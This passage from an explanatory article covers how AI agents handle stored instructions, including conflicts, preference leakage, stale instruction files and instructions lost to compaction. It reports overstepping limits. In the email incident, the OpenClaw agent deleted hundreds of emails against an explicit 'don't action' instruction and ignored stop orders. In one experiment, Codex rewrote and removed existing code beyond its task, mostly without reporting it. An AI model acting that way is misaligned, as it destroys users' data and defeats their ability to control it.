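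In a team, the project instruction file and a new request can have equal rank even when the people who wrote them differ in authority. A colleague may have put a rule in the file for good reasons, and the person typing may have no right to waive it. Two stored texts of equal rank can also conflict, although a second, contradictory file made no measurable difference in McMillan's sessions.

### Working out what the user meant

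When rank doesn't resolve the conflict, the agent has to infer what the user wants. People save effort when they speak, as the directors in the tangram experiments did, so a user who doesn't mention length may be relying on the stored limit. The user may also have forgotten the limit.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, treat this as a problem of probability. Let i be something the user might want, q the wording of the request, and m the stored preferences. Then:

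P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The first term on the right is the probability that a user who wanted i would have phrased the request this way. The second is the probability, before the user said anything, that they wanted i.

For the mortgage question, suppose this user wants to go over the limit in 10% of requests. When they do, they use a phrase like "explain in detail" 60% of the time. When they want a short answer, they still use one 5% of the time. All three numbers are assumptions. The probability that the user wants a long answer is then:

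(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 0.57

A long answer is the better guess, but it will be wrong 43% of the time. If either mistake wastes four minutes of the user's time, guessing wastes an average of 1.7 minutes. A question that takes the user half a minute is therefore worth asking.

Whether the agent should ask depends heavily on how much time a mistake wastes, and also on how clearly the wording points one way. If a mistake wastes less than about 70 seconds, which is probably true of many chat answers, the agent should guess. If it wastes four minutes, asking is worthwhile when the probability that the user wants a long answer is between 12.5% and 87.5%. If people who want a short answer use "in detail" only 1% of the time, that probability rises to 87%, and asking is barely worthwhile.

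Giving the short answer and offering a longer one often takes less of the user's time. If accepting the offer takes half a minute, users spend about 17 seconds on average, because only the 57% who want more detail have to reply. This works for explanations but not for actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing a client.

The calculation is the same whether the user has forgotten the limit or wants an exception. Someone who remembers the limit and wants to exceed it has a reason to mention it, so silence is evidence that the user forgot. Both users want more than 100 words, so the current answer doesn't depend on which is true. But a user who forgot the limit may want to delete it once reminded.

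Feng, Gan and colleagues turned the formula into a method for chat assistants. A model generates the request a user would have made for each possible intent and compares it with the actual request. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. If they had wanted their usual music, they would probably have worded the request differently. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the method handled every stored preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt.

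### Whether models report a conflict

An agent that can't tell what the user wants could at least mention the conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this. It took 100 detailed instructions, mostly for writing tasks, and added constraints that contradicted existing ones. One instruction required an email to have both exactly five sentences and at least ten.

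When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, the better models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when simply given the instruction, most models answered it without mentioning the conflict. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o failed to mention them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the six models in this test, asking for clarification 36% of the time and explaining its own choice another 9%.

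Models were also more likely to satisfy whichever constraint came later in the instruction. This would favour a new request over a stored rule, since the request usually comes last. But both constraints were in the same message, so the result may not apply to a rule stored months earlier.

He and colleagues then added a prompt telling four of the models to look for conflicts and ask about them. With one conflict present, the models asked for clarification in 82–96% of cases, up from 0–7%. They also asked about conflicts in 22–53% of the instructions that had none.

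If a needless question takes half a minute, those false alarms add between 7 and 16 seconds to the average conflict-free request. In the mortgage example, a justified question saves about 1.2 minutes, so the prompt would save time overall only if at least 10% to 19% of requests contained a conflict, depending on the model. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms. The test instructions were also unusually crowded, with six types of constraint in about 139 words, which gave the models many possible conflicts to ask about.

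### Preferences applied where they don't belong

A stored preference can also spoil the response to a request that doesn't contradict it. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen in chat assistants: cross-domain leakage, where information from one part of a user's life turns up in another, and sycophancy, where stored information makes the model too ready to agree with the user.

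Feng, Gan and colleagues tested for leakage by giving models a request and one stored preference. The models had to decide whether to ignore the preference, include it alongside general suggestions, or base the whole answer on it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time, while the four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The models scored this low even though the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied.

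GPT-5 scored only 12% at ignoring preferences, compared with 28% for the older GPT-4.1. Feng, Gan and colleagues suggest that more capable models do worse because they attend more to everything in the context. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write messages on behalf of invented users to recipients such as a loan officer or a tax agent. Each of the ten users had five preferences about how the assistant should write, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Some preferences, such as bold formatting, could suit a formal message, but most didn't.

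The models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences they should have left out. One explained a rental history to a tenant screening company in the style of a comedian, and another signed a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo". Every model could list all the preferences when asked, so forgetting didn't cause these errors. Mistral 7B applied the fewest unwanted preferences, but it also applied only half of the suitable ones, so it was mostly ignoring preferences in general. Turning on explicit reasoning in two models made them apply more of both the suitable and the unwanted preferences.

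The researchers also tried a prompt that told four models to include preferences only where they suited the task.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the added prompt | Suitable preferences applied | With the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
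| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

An average message had 3.3 unsuitable preferences and 1.7 suitable ones. With Gemini, the prompt removed about 2.4 of the unsuitable preferences per message and fewer than 0.1 of the suitable ones. The gain would be smaller for a user whose preferences usually fit. The test used only clear cases, on which three of the researchers had independently agreed, and few people store a preference for sounding like a comedian. Subtler preferences are harder to judge, though mistakes with them are less embarrassing.

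These findings seem at odds with those of Feng, Ma and Chersoni, who found that assistants often failed to use what they remembered. The type of preference may explain the difference. A model can add an emoji or a nickname to any message without further thought, but an allergy affects a restaurant suggestion only if the model works out the connection. This explanation fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that emojis and nicknames were among the preferences models had the most trouble leaving out, but nobody has tested it directly.

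*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) compared assistants with and without memory on 1,700 questions. Some questions had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as one about web protocols from someone who often talked about cooking. Others invited the assistant to agree with a false claim, or checked whether it kept repeating the same personal details. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system.

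An assistant without memory can't bring up cooking in the wrong place, so part of this drop was inevitable. The comparison between memory systems is more useful. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called MEMOS scored 77.9 on answering questions about the user's past, compared with 48.7 for plain retrieval, but it scored 41.9 on restraint, compared with 56.0. Most of the systems retrieved something even when nothing was relevant, and the models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

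All of these tests involved answering questions or writing messages. *PersistBench* leaves tool-using agents to future work, so it isn't clear how often a coding agent applies one project's preferences to another.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to put the exception in the rule, as in "Keep replies under 100 words unless I ask for detail." The last five words take perhaps 15 seconds to add. In the mortgage example, about one request in ten contains a phrase like "in detail", and each would otherwise justify a half-minute question. Adding the exception would therefore save as much time as it took after about five requests. The user can also see which phrase lifts the limit. However, this only works for exceptions the author can foresee, and a rule with six exceptions is harder to follow than one with none.

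A general clause covers cases that nobody foresaw, for example "If a request conflicts with these preferences, follow the request for that task only." The words "for that task only" keep the agent from treating a single exception as a permanent change. The clause belongs with a person's own preferences, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions or the CLAUDE.md in their home folder. In a shared project file, it would let anyone waive "Never push directly to the main branch" by asking for a push. It also doesn't stop a preference for emojis from leaking into a letter to a loan officer, because a user who asks for the letter hasn't said anything about emojis.

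To prevent leakage, a user can add a line telling the assistant to apply preferences only where they suit the recipient and the task. Yoon and colleagues found that a similar line helped all four models they tested, but Feng, Gan and colleagues found that, on the commercial assistant's failures, a reminder lowered the share of fully correct cases from 48% to 13%. Anyone who adds one should try it on a few typical requests first.

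Memory systems can also filter or condense what they retrieve before the model sees it. Hu and colleagues found that the methods that reduced over-personalization most, by up to 20%, also lowered scores on ordinary memory questions by up to 8.5%. Gentler methods left those scores roughly unchanged but reduced over-personalization by no more than 6.7%. For a stored style preference, it seems better to narrow the scope by hand, as in "Use emojis when chatting with me, but not in anything I send to other people."

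Developers can have the model review its own draft for violations of higher-ranking instructions. In tests by Kariyappa and Suh, this reduced failures to follow rules by 81–99% in three models, with little effect on requests without a conflict. It raised the typical response time by 48%. Checking only the request, while the model writes its answer, added just 17% but missed errors in the answer itself. Both methods enforce the ranking of instructions, so they help a developer more than a user whose own preferences conflict.

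Of these remedies, only reporting the conflict brings a hidden rule to the user's attention. The assistant can write "I went over your 100-word limit because you asked for detail," which takes about three seconds to read. If a developer wants to keep the system prompt confidential, the assistant can still mention that a length limit applies without quoting the prompt. An agent working unattended can report the conflict in its final summary.

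A user can request such reports by adding a line, but that gives the model another instruction to follow. When McCauley and colleagues required a scripted refusal as well as compliance with the rule, DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, although other models improved. A short report in the model's own words should be easier to produce than an exact script, and a missing report leaves the user no worse off than before.

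## When an instruction has gone out of date

A stored instruction can also cause trouble even if no request contradicts it. An instruction goes stale when a change in the project or the user makes it wrong. For example, a team may switch its code from print to logging but leave "Report progress with `print()`" in the instruction file. Agents then load the old line in every session, and the only evidence against it is in the code.

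### How common stale instructions are

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for instruction files that name functions, files or libraries no longer in the project. They used DOCER, a tool designed for README files and wikis. It picks out likely names in the current instruction file and searches for each one in both the project's current code and its code from when developers first added the instruction file. A name found only in the older code counts as stale.

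In a random sample of 356 public repositories with instruction files, the tool flagged at least one stale reference in 82 (23.0%). Only 230 of the 18,048 references were stale, and at least half of the affected repositories had just one. For example, the file for the project dagu mentioned `runDAGs`, a function that developers had apparently renamed when they rewrote the user interface.

The true share could be lower or higher. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and found 32 genuine cases, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear ones. If every affected repository had only one flagged reference, counting only the genuine cases would reduce the share to about 15%. But the method misses names that developers added in later edits, and it can't detect an outdated convention such as the line about print. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that existing tools can find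 the problem, not as a precise estimate of how common it is.

Maintenance records provide weaker evidence. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* examined 448 files and found only one recorded change for 40.4% of them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of instruction files after adding them.

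A single recorded change doesn't prove that a file is stale, because its contents may still be right, and the same is true of the single commits that dos Santos and colleagues counted. The data behind the 40.4% also come from pull requests by coding agents, so they presumably miss edits that developers made directly. Frequent edits don't prove that a file is up to date either, since people often change one line without rereading the others.

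When a project has several instruction files, a team may also update one and forget another. The template study compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository, and 16.1% of the pairs would lead agents to behave differently. In Dawarich, an app for recording location history, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different programs for checking the format of JavaScript code. That may be deliberate, and about half of the pairs covered different parts of a project. The files are still hard to keep consistent. An AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md in the same repository typically covered almost the same topics but shared fewer than a third of their headings, so searching for a heading often won't find the matching section.

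### Agents follow the file when the code disagrees

An agent may follow a stale instruction even when reading the code could show that it is out of date. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on projects whose written standard contradicted the working code on points such as how to store money. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice, such as using fractional amounts of money where the code used whole cents.

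To measure the harm from a stale standard, the researchers kept the better practice in the code and changed only the standards document. Agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard was stale. The experiment ran ten trials per condition and scored 3,385 decisions in total. A stale standard was therefore worse than none, though agents without a standard often failed to pick up the better practice from the code alone.

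If we put these rates (b = 0.33 and q = 0) into the break-even formula and keep the other values from the worked example, the user loses about 23 seconds per session to the stale rule. That is roughly three times the 7.8 seconds that the written rule saved, so a month with the stale rule would cancel about three months of savings. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation combines two unrelated experiments.

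Mohammadi and colleagues didn't establish why the written standard prevailed. Xu and Wu proposed an explanation and tested a remedy based on it. They built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files specified different conventions from the ones the code used. Each project came with a request for a new feature, which required the model to choose between the two sources four or five times. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice. For each kind, the file and the code swapped conventions between projects, so that a model's bias towards one convention wouldn't favour either source.

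Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, worked on every project twice as it was and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, making 320 runs in total. The sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the code and documentation disagree, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply.

| Result | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex, no sentence | Codex, with sentence |
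|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict but still mostly followed the file. In one reply, it listed the modules that used logging and other older conventions as going "against CLAUDE.md", so it had assumed the code was at fault. With the sentence, 91.4% of all choices followed the code.

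Codex did more damage. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. The other 60 runs were less harmful, but in nearly all of them Codex did not report the conflict, so the user would have had to read the code to find the mismatch.

Xu and Wu attribute these results to how the two sources reach the model. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, but the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool, which the instruction hierarchy ranks lower. "Use `print()` for progress messages" therefore still outranks the code after the code has stopped matching it. They think the extra sentence works because it is also an instruction and addresses conflicts between the file and the code.

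The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary how the file or the code reached the model. An agent may also follow a written rule because it takes the rule as what the team wants. Existing code often breaks a rule that a team has just adopted, and Claude Code's remark about the modules would make sense in such a project. To separate the two explanations, researchers could deliver the same rule as tool output and see whether agents still prefer it to the code.

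### When the file is right and the code should change

Suppose a team discovers rounding errors and adds the rule "Store amounts of money as whole cents", while 30 older modules still use decimals. An agent with the extra sentence would probably use decimals in the new code, which somebody would later have to convert too. Xu and Wu couldn't observe this harm, because they treated the file as the outdated source in all 40 projects. But their feature requests didn't mention conventions, so agents would presumably have made much the same choices if the file had been right.

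In their results, agents without the sentence follow the file in 90.1% of choices and the code in 4.2%. With it, they follow the code in 91.4% and the file in at most 8.6%. On these figures, if both kinds of mistake take equally long to fix, the sentence is worth adding only when the code is right in at least about half of the conflicts. That seems likely in a project with a neglected instruction file and unlikely in one halfway through a planned change.

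The sentence is meant for the file in the user's home folder, so it applies to both kinds of project. Someone who works on both could instead put it only in their private instruction file for the neglected project. A team that is changing its code can also state in the rule which way the code is changing, as in "Store amounts of money as whole cents. The modules in `src/legacy` still use decimals, so don't copy them." Nobody has tested whether agents would follow such a rule over a general sentence that favours existing code.

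Xu and Wu suggest that the makers of coding agents put the preference for existing code in the system prompt. That would help many users who never look at their instruction files, but it would also affect every team whose file is more up to date than its code. A safer default would be for the agent to report the inconsistencies, which is useful whichever source is right. The agent might still make the wrong choice, but the user would know which line to check.

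### Stale commands and locations

An agent sent to a folder that no longer exists usually gets an error, but one that follows a wrong convention can produce code that runs without errors. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examined three real outdated lines that pointed to the wrong place. The instruction file for pyflow, a program that analyses Python code, gave a test command for a folder whose tests had moved. The one for cog, which packages machine-learning models, named the wrong file for part of the code. In aghub, the steps for adding a component pointed to a folder that developers had moved.

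The researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs across the three projects, with each line left stale, corrected or removed. With five to seven repeats, this made 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old location.

| Instruction | Later edits that left the line stale | Runs using the old location, line stale | Line removed | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
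| Test command in pyflow | 2 | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location in cog | 13 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure in aghub | 4 | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Whether agents used a stale line depended largely on the task. Every fix in pyflow ended with running the tests, so nearly every run reached the outdated command. None of the bugs in cog required the file named in the stale line. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

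The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and they did no worse with the stale lines than with the corrected ones. A benchmark that counted only successful fixes would have missed the problem. The clearest difference was in pyflow, where Sonnet made a median of about 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the correct one. This result is exploratory, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs in pyflow varied a lot and showed no reliable difference, and there was none overall for either model in the other two projects.

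Two extra tool calls may take only a few seconds, and the user might not notice them. More worryingly, the stale test command appeared to succeed when it had run no tests. The old folder was gone, but the agent had passed the output through a program that displays only the last few lines, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. Sonnet went on to run the right tests every time, but an agent that stopped at the reported success would have delivered an unchecked fix.

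Of the 133 runs that used an old location, 130 eventually found the current one. Only 21 mentioned the outdated path in the final reply, and none recommended correcting it. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. That was reasonable, since the request was only to fix a bug, but the next session starts with the same wrong line. A user could ask agents to report paths that don't exist and propose a correction. Xu and Wu's sentence made a similar request that worked for conventions, but nobody has tested it for paths.

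Both this experiment and the one by Mohammadi and colleagues support correcting a stale line rather than deleting it. With the test command deleted, Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls, as many as with the stale version, because it had to work out how to run the tests. When there isn't time to find the right wording, deleting a wrong convention is still better than leaving it in place, but deleting a useful command that has gone stale may save no work.

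### User memories that no longer hold

Memories about a person are harder to check, because there is no code to compare them with. A chat assistant may have stored that a user cycles to work and likes advice about cycling gear. If the user later asks how to recover from a broken leg, the assistant should stop suggesting bicycle routes for now, even though the question doesn't mention cycling.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models and memory systems on 400 scenarios like this, in which something the user says later makes an earlier memory out of date without retracting it. In half, the later statement concerns the same fact, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change follows indirectly, as with the broken leg. Both statements appeared among unrelated chats in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens,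 roughly 110,000 words.

They asked three questions about each scenario. One was direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another was worded as if the old situation still held, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was an ordinary request, such as planning the week's commute, where a good answer depended on the new situation. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the two kinds of scenario.

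| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
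| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

LightMem was the best of the existing memory systems, but it rarely revised what it had stored. When new information arrived, LightMem retrieved three stored entries to compare with it. The old memory was among those three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, so it stored both versions. When a question assumed the old situation, LightMem gave the wrong answer 99% of the time even when it had retrieved the new information.

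CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype. When new information arrives, it keeps each related memory, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. It also looks for memories that the change could affect indirectly, so a move to another city can lead it to recheck a memory of an old commute. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although Gemini did much better on ordinary requests. CUPMEM might do less well on a benchmark that other people designed.

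The column for false assumptions probably exaggerates the problem. The leg may have healed, and someone who says they ride every day has given newer evidence than the memory of an accident. Some of the indirect scenarios are also debatable. In one, a person used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot in dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that they have moved, though they could be on holiday. The direct questions are fairer, and GPT-5.4 answered only 22% of them correctly. Newer models may do better.

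The benchmark deliberately leaves out changes that users announce. In experiments by Feng, Ma and Chersoni, Mem0 recalled nearly all preferences that users stated outright, so it should help to say "I've stopped cycling to work, so please update your memory." But the user has to remember that the assistant has a record of the cycling, which is difficult if the assistant stored it without being asked.

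### Who should review an instruction, and when

The template study recommends reviewing an instruction file after an agent makes a related mistake, when related parts of the project change, and from time to time. These triggers fit how some teams already work. In the recorded changes, 65.2% of edits to CLAUDE.md files came in the same pull request as a code change, and 48.2% of edits to Copilot instruction files followed a recent agent pull request that had failed or needed heavy review.

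A review when the code changes is the most valuable of the three, because it can prevent the instruction from going stale. Someone who moves a test folder can search the instruction files for its old name in a few seconds. A program can do the same for every proposed change and warn when a name in the instruction file has disappeared from the code. Treude and Baltes point out that their method needs only standard search commands. About a quarter of its reports are false and others are unclear, so it should warn people and not block their work.

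Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the warning. On average across the four file formats in the template study, only 18.8% of files named an owner or contact, and 26.6% included guidance on when to update them. The typical file had a single recorded author, who may be the only person who knows why a rule exists. A line such as "Ask the payments team before changing this section" takes little space and gives a colleague someone to ask.

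Regular reviews catch what the other two triggers miss. The study doesn't establish how often to hold them, but a simple calculation can help. Suppose someone reviews an instruction every T months and each review takes c minutes. Let h be the chance per month that the instruction goes stale, N the number of sessions per month that load it, and d the average minutes lost per session while it is stale.

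Reviews take c/T minutes per month. If hT is small, the chance that the instruction goes stale between two reviews is about hT. On average this happens halfway through the interval, so the instruction stays wrong for T/2 months and wastes NdT/2 minutes. Multiplying by hT gives an expected loss of hNdT²/2 minutes per interval, or hNdT/2 per month:

Cost per month = c/T + hNdT/2

More frequent reviews increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

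T = √(2c/(hNd))

This example assumes c = 2 minutes, h = 0.05, N = 100 and d = 0.5 minutes. Five people who each have one session per working day would have about 100 sessions a month. The value of d is close to the loss in the worked example (0.3 × 0.55 × 3 minutes, or about 0.5) if agents follow a correct rule 55% of the time and never do what the user wants when the rule is stale. Nobody seems to have measured h. With these inputs, T = √(4/2.5), or about 1.3 months.

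At that interval, reviews and losses together take about 38 minutes over a year. With no reviews, the expected loss in the first year is about 150 minutes. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since monthly reviews add only about 3% to the lowest possible total, but quarterly reviews add 40%.

The best interval between reviews depends more on who uses the instruction. For one person with 20 sessions a month, it is 2.8 months. For a company with 1,000 developers and 20,000 sessions a month, it is under three days, so an automatic check makes more sense. If a stale path wastes only three seconds per session, the team of five can wait four months. Reviewing 40 similar instructions together doesn't change the interval, because the time per review and the chance that something has gone stale increase by the same factor.

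Reviews prompted by code changes also make the regular ones less urgent. If the prompted reviews immediately catch three-quarters of stale instructions, h falls to a quarter of its value and T doubles to about 2.5 months. The formula assumes that a reviewer notices every stale line, which is optimistic. Developers edited the instruction files in cog 13 times without correcting the outdated location, presumably because they were working on other lines. A reviewer should run the commands and open the paths instead of just reading the text, starting with the commands that most sessions use.

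### Expiry dates and checks against the source

If a program can check an instruction, c is close to zero, and the formula favours checking the instruction every time an agent uses it. GitHub designed Copilot's memory this way. Copilot stores facts about a repository, such as a coding convention, with references to the code that supports them. According to GitHub, Copilot checks those references against the current branch before it uses a fact, and it uses only facts that pass.

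GitHub (2026) considered a separate service to clean up the stored facts, but expected it to be complicated and expensive. Copilot would still have needed to check facts when using them, because developers work on several branches at once. A convention from one branch may not exist on another, and the team may never merge the first branch. Checking whether a few lines of code still support a fact is much easier than finding a useful fact in a large project.

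This should work well for the outdated test command, since the folder it depended on no longer exists. It is less reliable when the supporting code is still there but the team has changed its mind. If a memory about print refers to one old script that nobody has converted, the check could pass even though the rest of the project uses logging. If a decision left no trace in the code, there is nothing to check. Like the extra sentence from Xu and Wu, the method favours the existing code, so it can't confirm a rule that the team has adopted but not yet applied. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) claims that Copilot never uses stale or inaccurate context, but such a check can't guarantee that.

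Copilot's memories also expire. That announcement gives a 28-day limit for all memories, while the VS Code documentation applies it only to facts and preferences that go unused. The narrower limit seems better because, with h = 0.05, about 95% of memories would still be right after 28 days, and deleting them all would discard around 20 good ones for each stale one. But a limit based on use would delete a preference for a yearly report. It could also keep a wrong memory that agents use every day, as they used the stale test command, unless another check catches it.

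For instructions that people write themselves, a condition is often better than a date. "Use React 18 patterns until `package.json` lists React 19" remains correct however long the change takes. "Use the React version in `package.json`" is simpler and doesn't need updating after later upgrades. Xu and Wu describe a skill file for agents at the software company Supabase that still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 for 13 days after the team had moved to React 19. A reference to the source of the version number would have avoided this error.

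For personal preferences, the user is usually the only such source. Copilot users can review and delete their own preferences in their settings, and repository owners can do the same for facts about a project, according to GitHub (2026). Asking the agent to forget something only marks the memory down and doesn't permanently delete it. When a memory affects an important answer, the assistant could ask, "Do you still cycle to work?" The user can reply in a few seconds, and the assistant can then update the memory for later conversations.

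## When an instruction stops applying without notice

An instruction can be correct and up to date and still fail because its text no longer reaches the model. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to review her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent archived or deleted hundreds of emails anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

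Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. That test had worked for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process.

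The loss of the earlier instruction may not fully explain the agent's behavior. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The reply is weak evidence, because her question repeated the rule and the agent could have agreed without any record of it. But she had also told the agent to stop while it was deleting, and the loss doesn't explain why it ignored those new orders. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message, so the wording of her orders may have mattered.

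Compaction is only one way an instruction can get lost. The software may not load the text at all, may load only part of it, may fail to retrieve it from memory, or may not pass it to a helper agent. Text that stays in the context window can also lose influence as the conversation grows. In each case, the user sees only that the agent isn't following the rule, but the fixes are different.

### Text that never loads

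If the software never loads an instruction, the agent usually fails to follow it from the first session. Sometimes the instruction works for one colleague but not another because they start the agent in different folders or use different products.

File names are a common cause of this problem. Older versions of Claude Code read only CLAUDE.md. Newer ones can also read AGENTS.md but, according to Anthropic, by default they do so only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the folder where the user starts the agent or in any folder above it. If a team keeps its rules in AGENTS.md and one developer creates a CLAUDE.local.md there to try out a private rule, Claude Code stops loading the team's file for that developer. The private rule works, so nothing looks wrong. A setting that loads both kinds of file prevents this.

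Imports and path patterns can also fail without notice. The first time a project's instruction file imports text from outside the project, Claude Code prompts the user for approval. If the user declines, Claude Code leaves the text out and doesn't prompt again. It also skips an import if its path is in quotation marks. In a path-scoped rule, a stray square bracket can make a pattern match no files. A formatting error in the rule's header makes Claude Code ignore the pattern and load the rule in every session.

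In Claude Code, the `/context` command lists the loaded instruction files, and a one-line notice appears when a path-scoped rule loads. In other products, a user can add a temporary line to the file, such as "Begin your first reply with the word heron", and start a new session with an unrelated question. If the word appears, the line has loaded. If it doesn't, the user can repeat the test once or twice, since agents sometimes ignore text they have received. Asking the agent to recite its instructions is less reliable, because it may open the file to answer.

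### Text cut off at a size limit

When a file exceeds a product's limit, the agent may follow the rules near the top and never those near the end. The test word can also reveal this problem if the user puts it on the last line. Another test is to move a failing rule to the top. McMillan found that position made no measurable difference in a file that loaded in full, so a clear improvement after the move suggests that the software had been cutting off the file.

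Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines of its own notes, so an instruction there can stop applying without anybody editing it. If a rule is on line 195 and the agent inserts ten lines above it, the rule moves to line 205 and no longer loads. A rule that has to apply every time is therefore safer in CLAUDE.md, which has no such cutoff.

### Memories the software doesn't retrieve

If the software retrieves a memory only when it seems relevant, the memory may work in some conversations and not in others, as with the workaround rule and the request to "simplify the network code". Retrieval can also get worse as the library grows, as in the tests of TellOnce, so a rule may start to fail just because the system has stored many others.

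To test for this, the user can repeat the failed request in a new chat and mention the subject of the memory, as in "Simplify the network code, including its comments." If the assistant now follows the preference, retrieval was probably the problem. Asking "What do I want you to do with comments?" doesn't help much, because the question contains the words the search relies on, and assistants often recall a preference when asked about it but don't use it in a related task. If retrieval keeps failing, the user can move the preference to custom instructions or an instruction file, which load without a search.

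### Rules that don't reach a helper agent

Coding agents can delegate part of a task to a helper agent with its own context window. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that a helper in Claude Code normally loads the project's CLAUDE.md, but not the conversation or the main agent's learned notes. A rule that the user typed in the chat therefore reaches the helper only if the main agent includes it in the task description it writes for the helper.

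Two built-in helpers, Explore and Plan, also skip CLAUDE.md to save room. If that file includes a rule to ignore an abandoned copy of the code in `src/old`, Explore may still search the folder and report what it finds there. The main agent has the rule but receives only the helper's final report, so it may not detect that the findings come from the wrong folder.

If violations of a rule occur only in delegated work, the helper agents may not have received the rule. To check, the user can repeat the task and ask the main agent to do it without helpers. If the main agent follows the rule, the user can tell it to include the rule in every task it delegates.

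### What compaction removes

Yue's case prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues to run a controlled experiment, reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They instructed an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words), the software replaced it with a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

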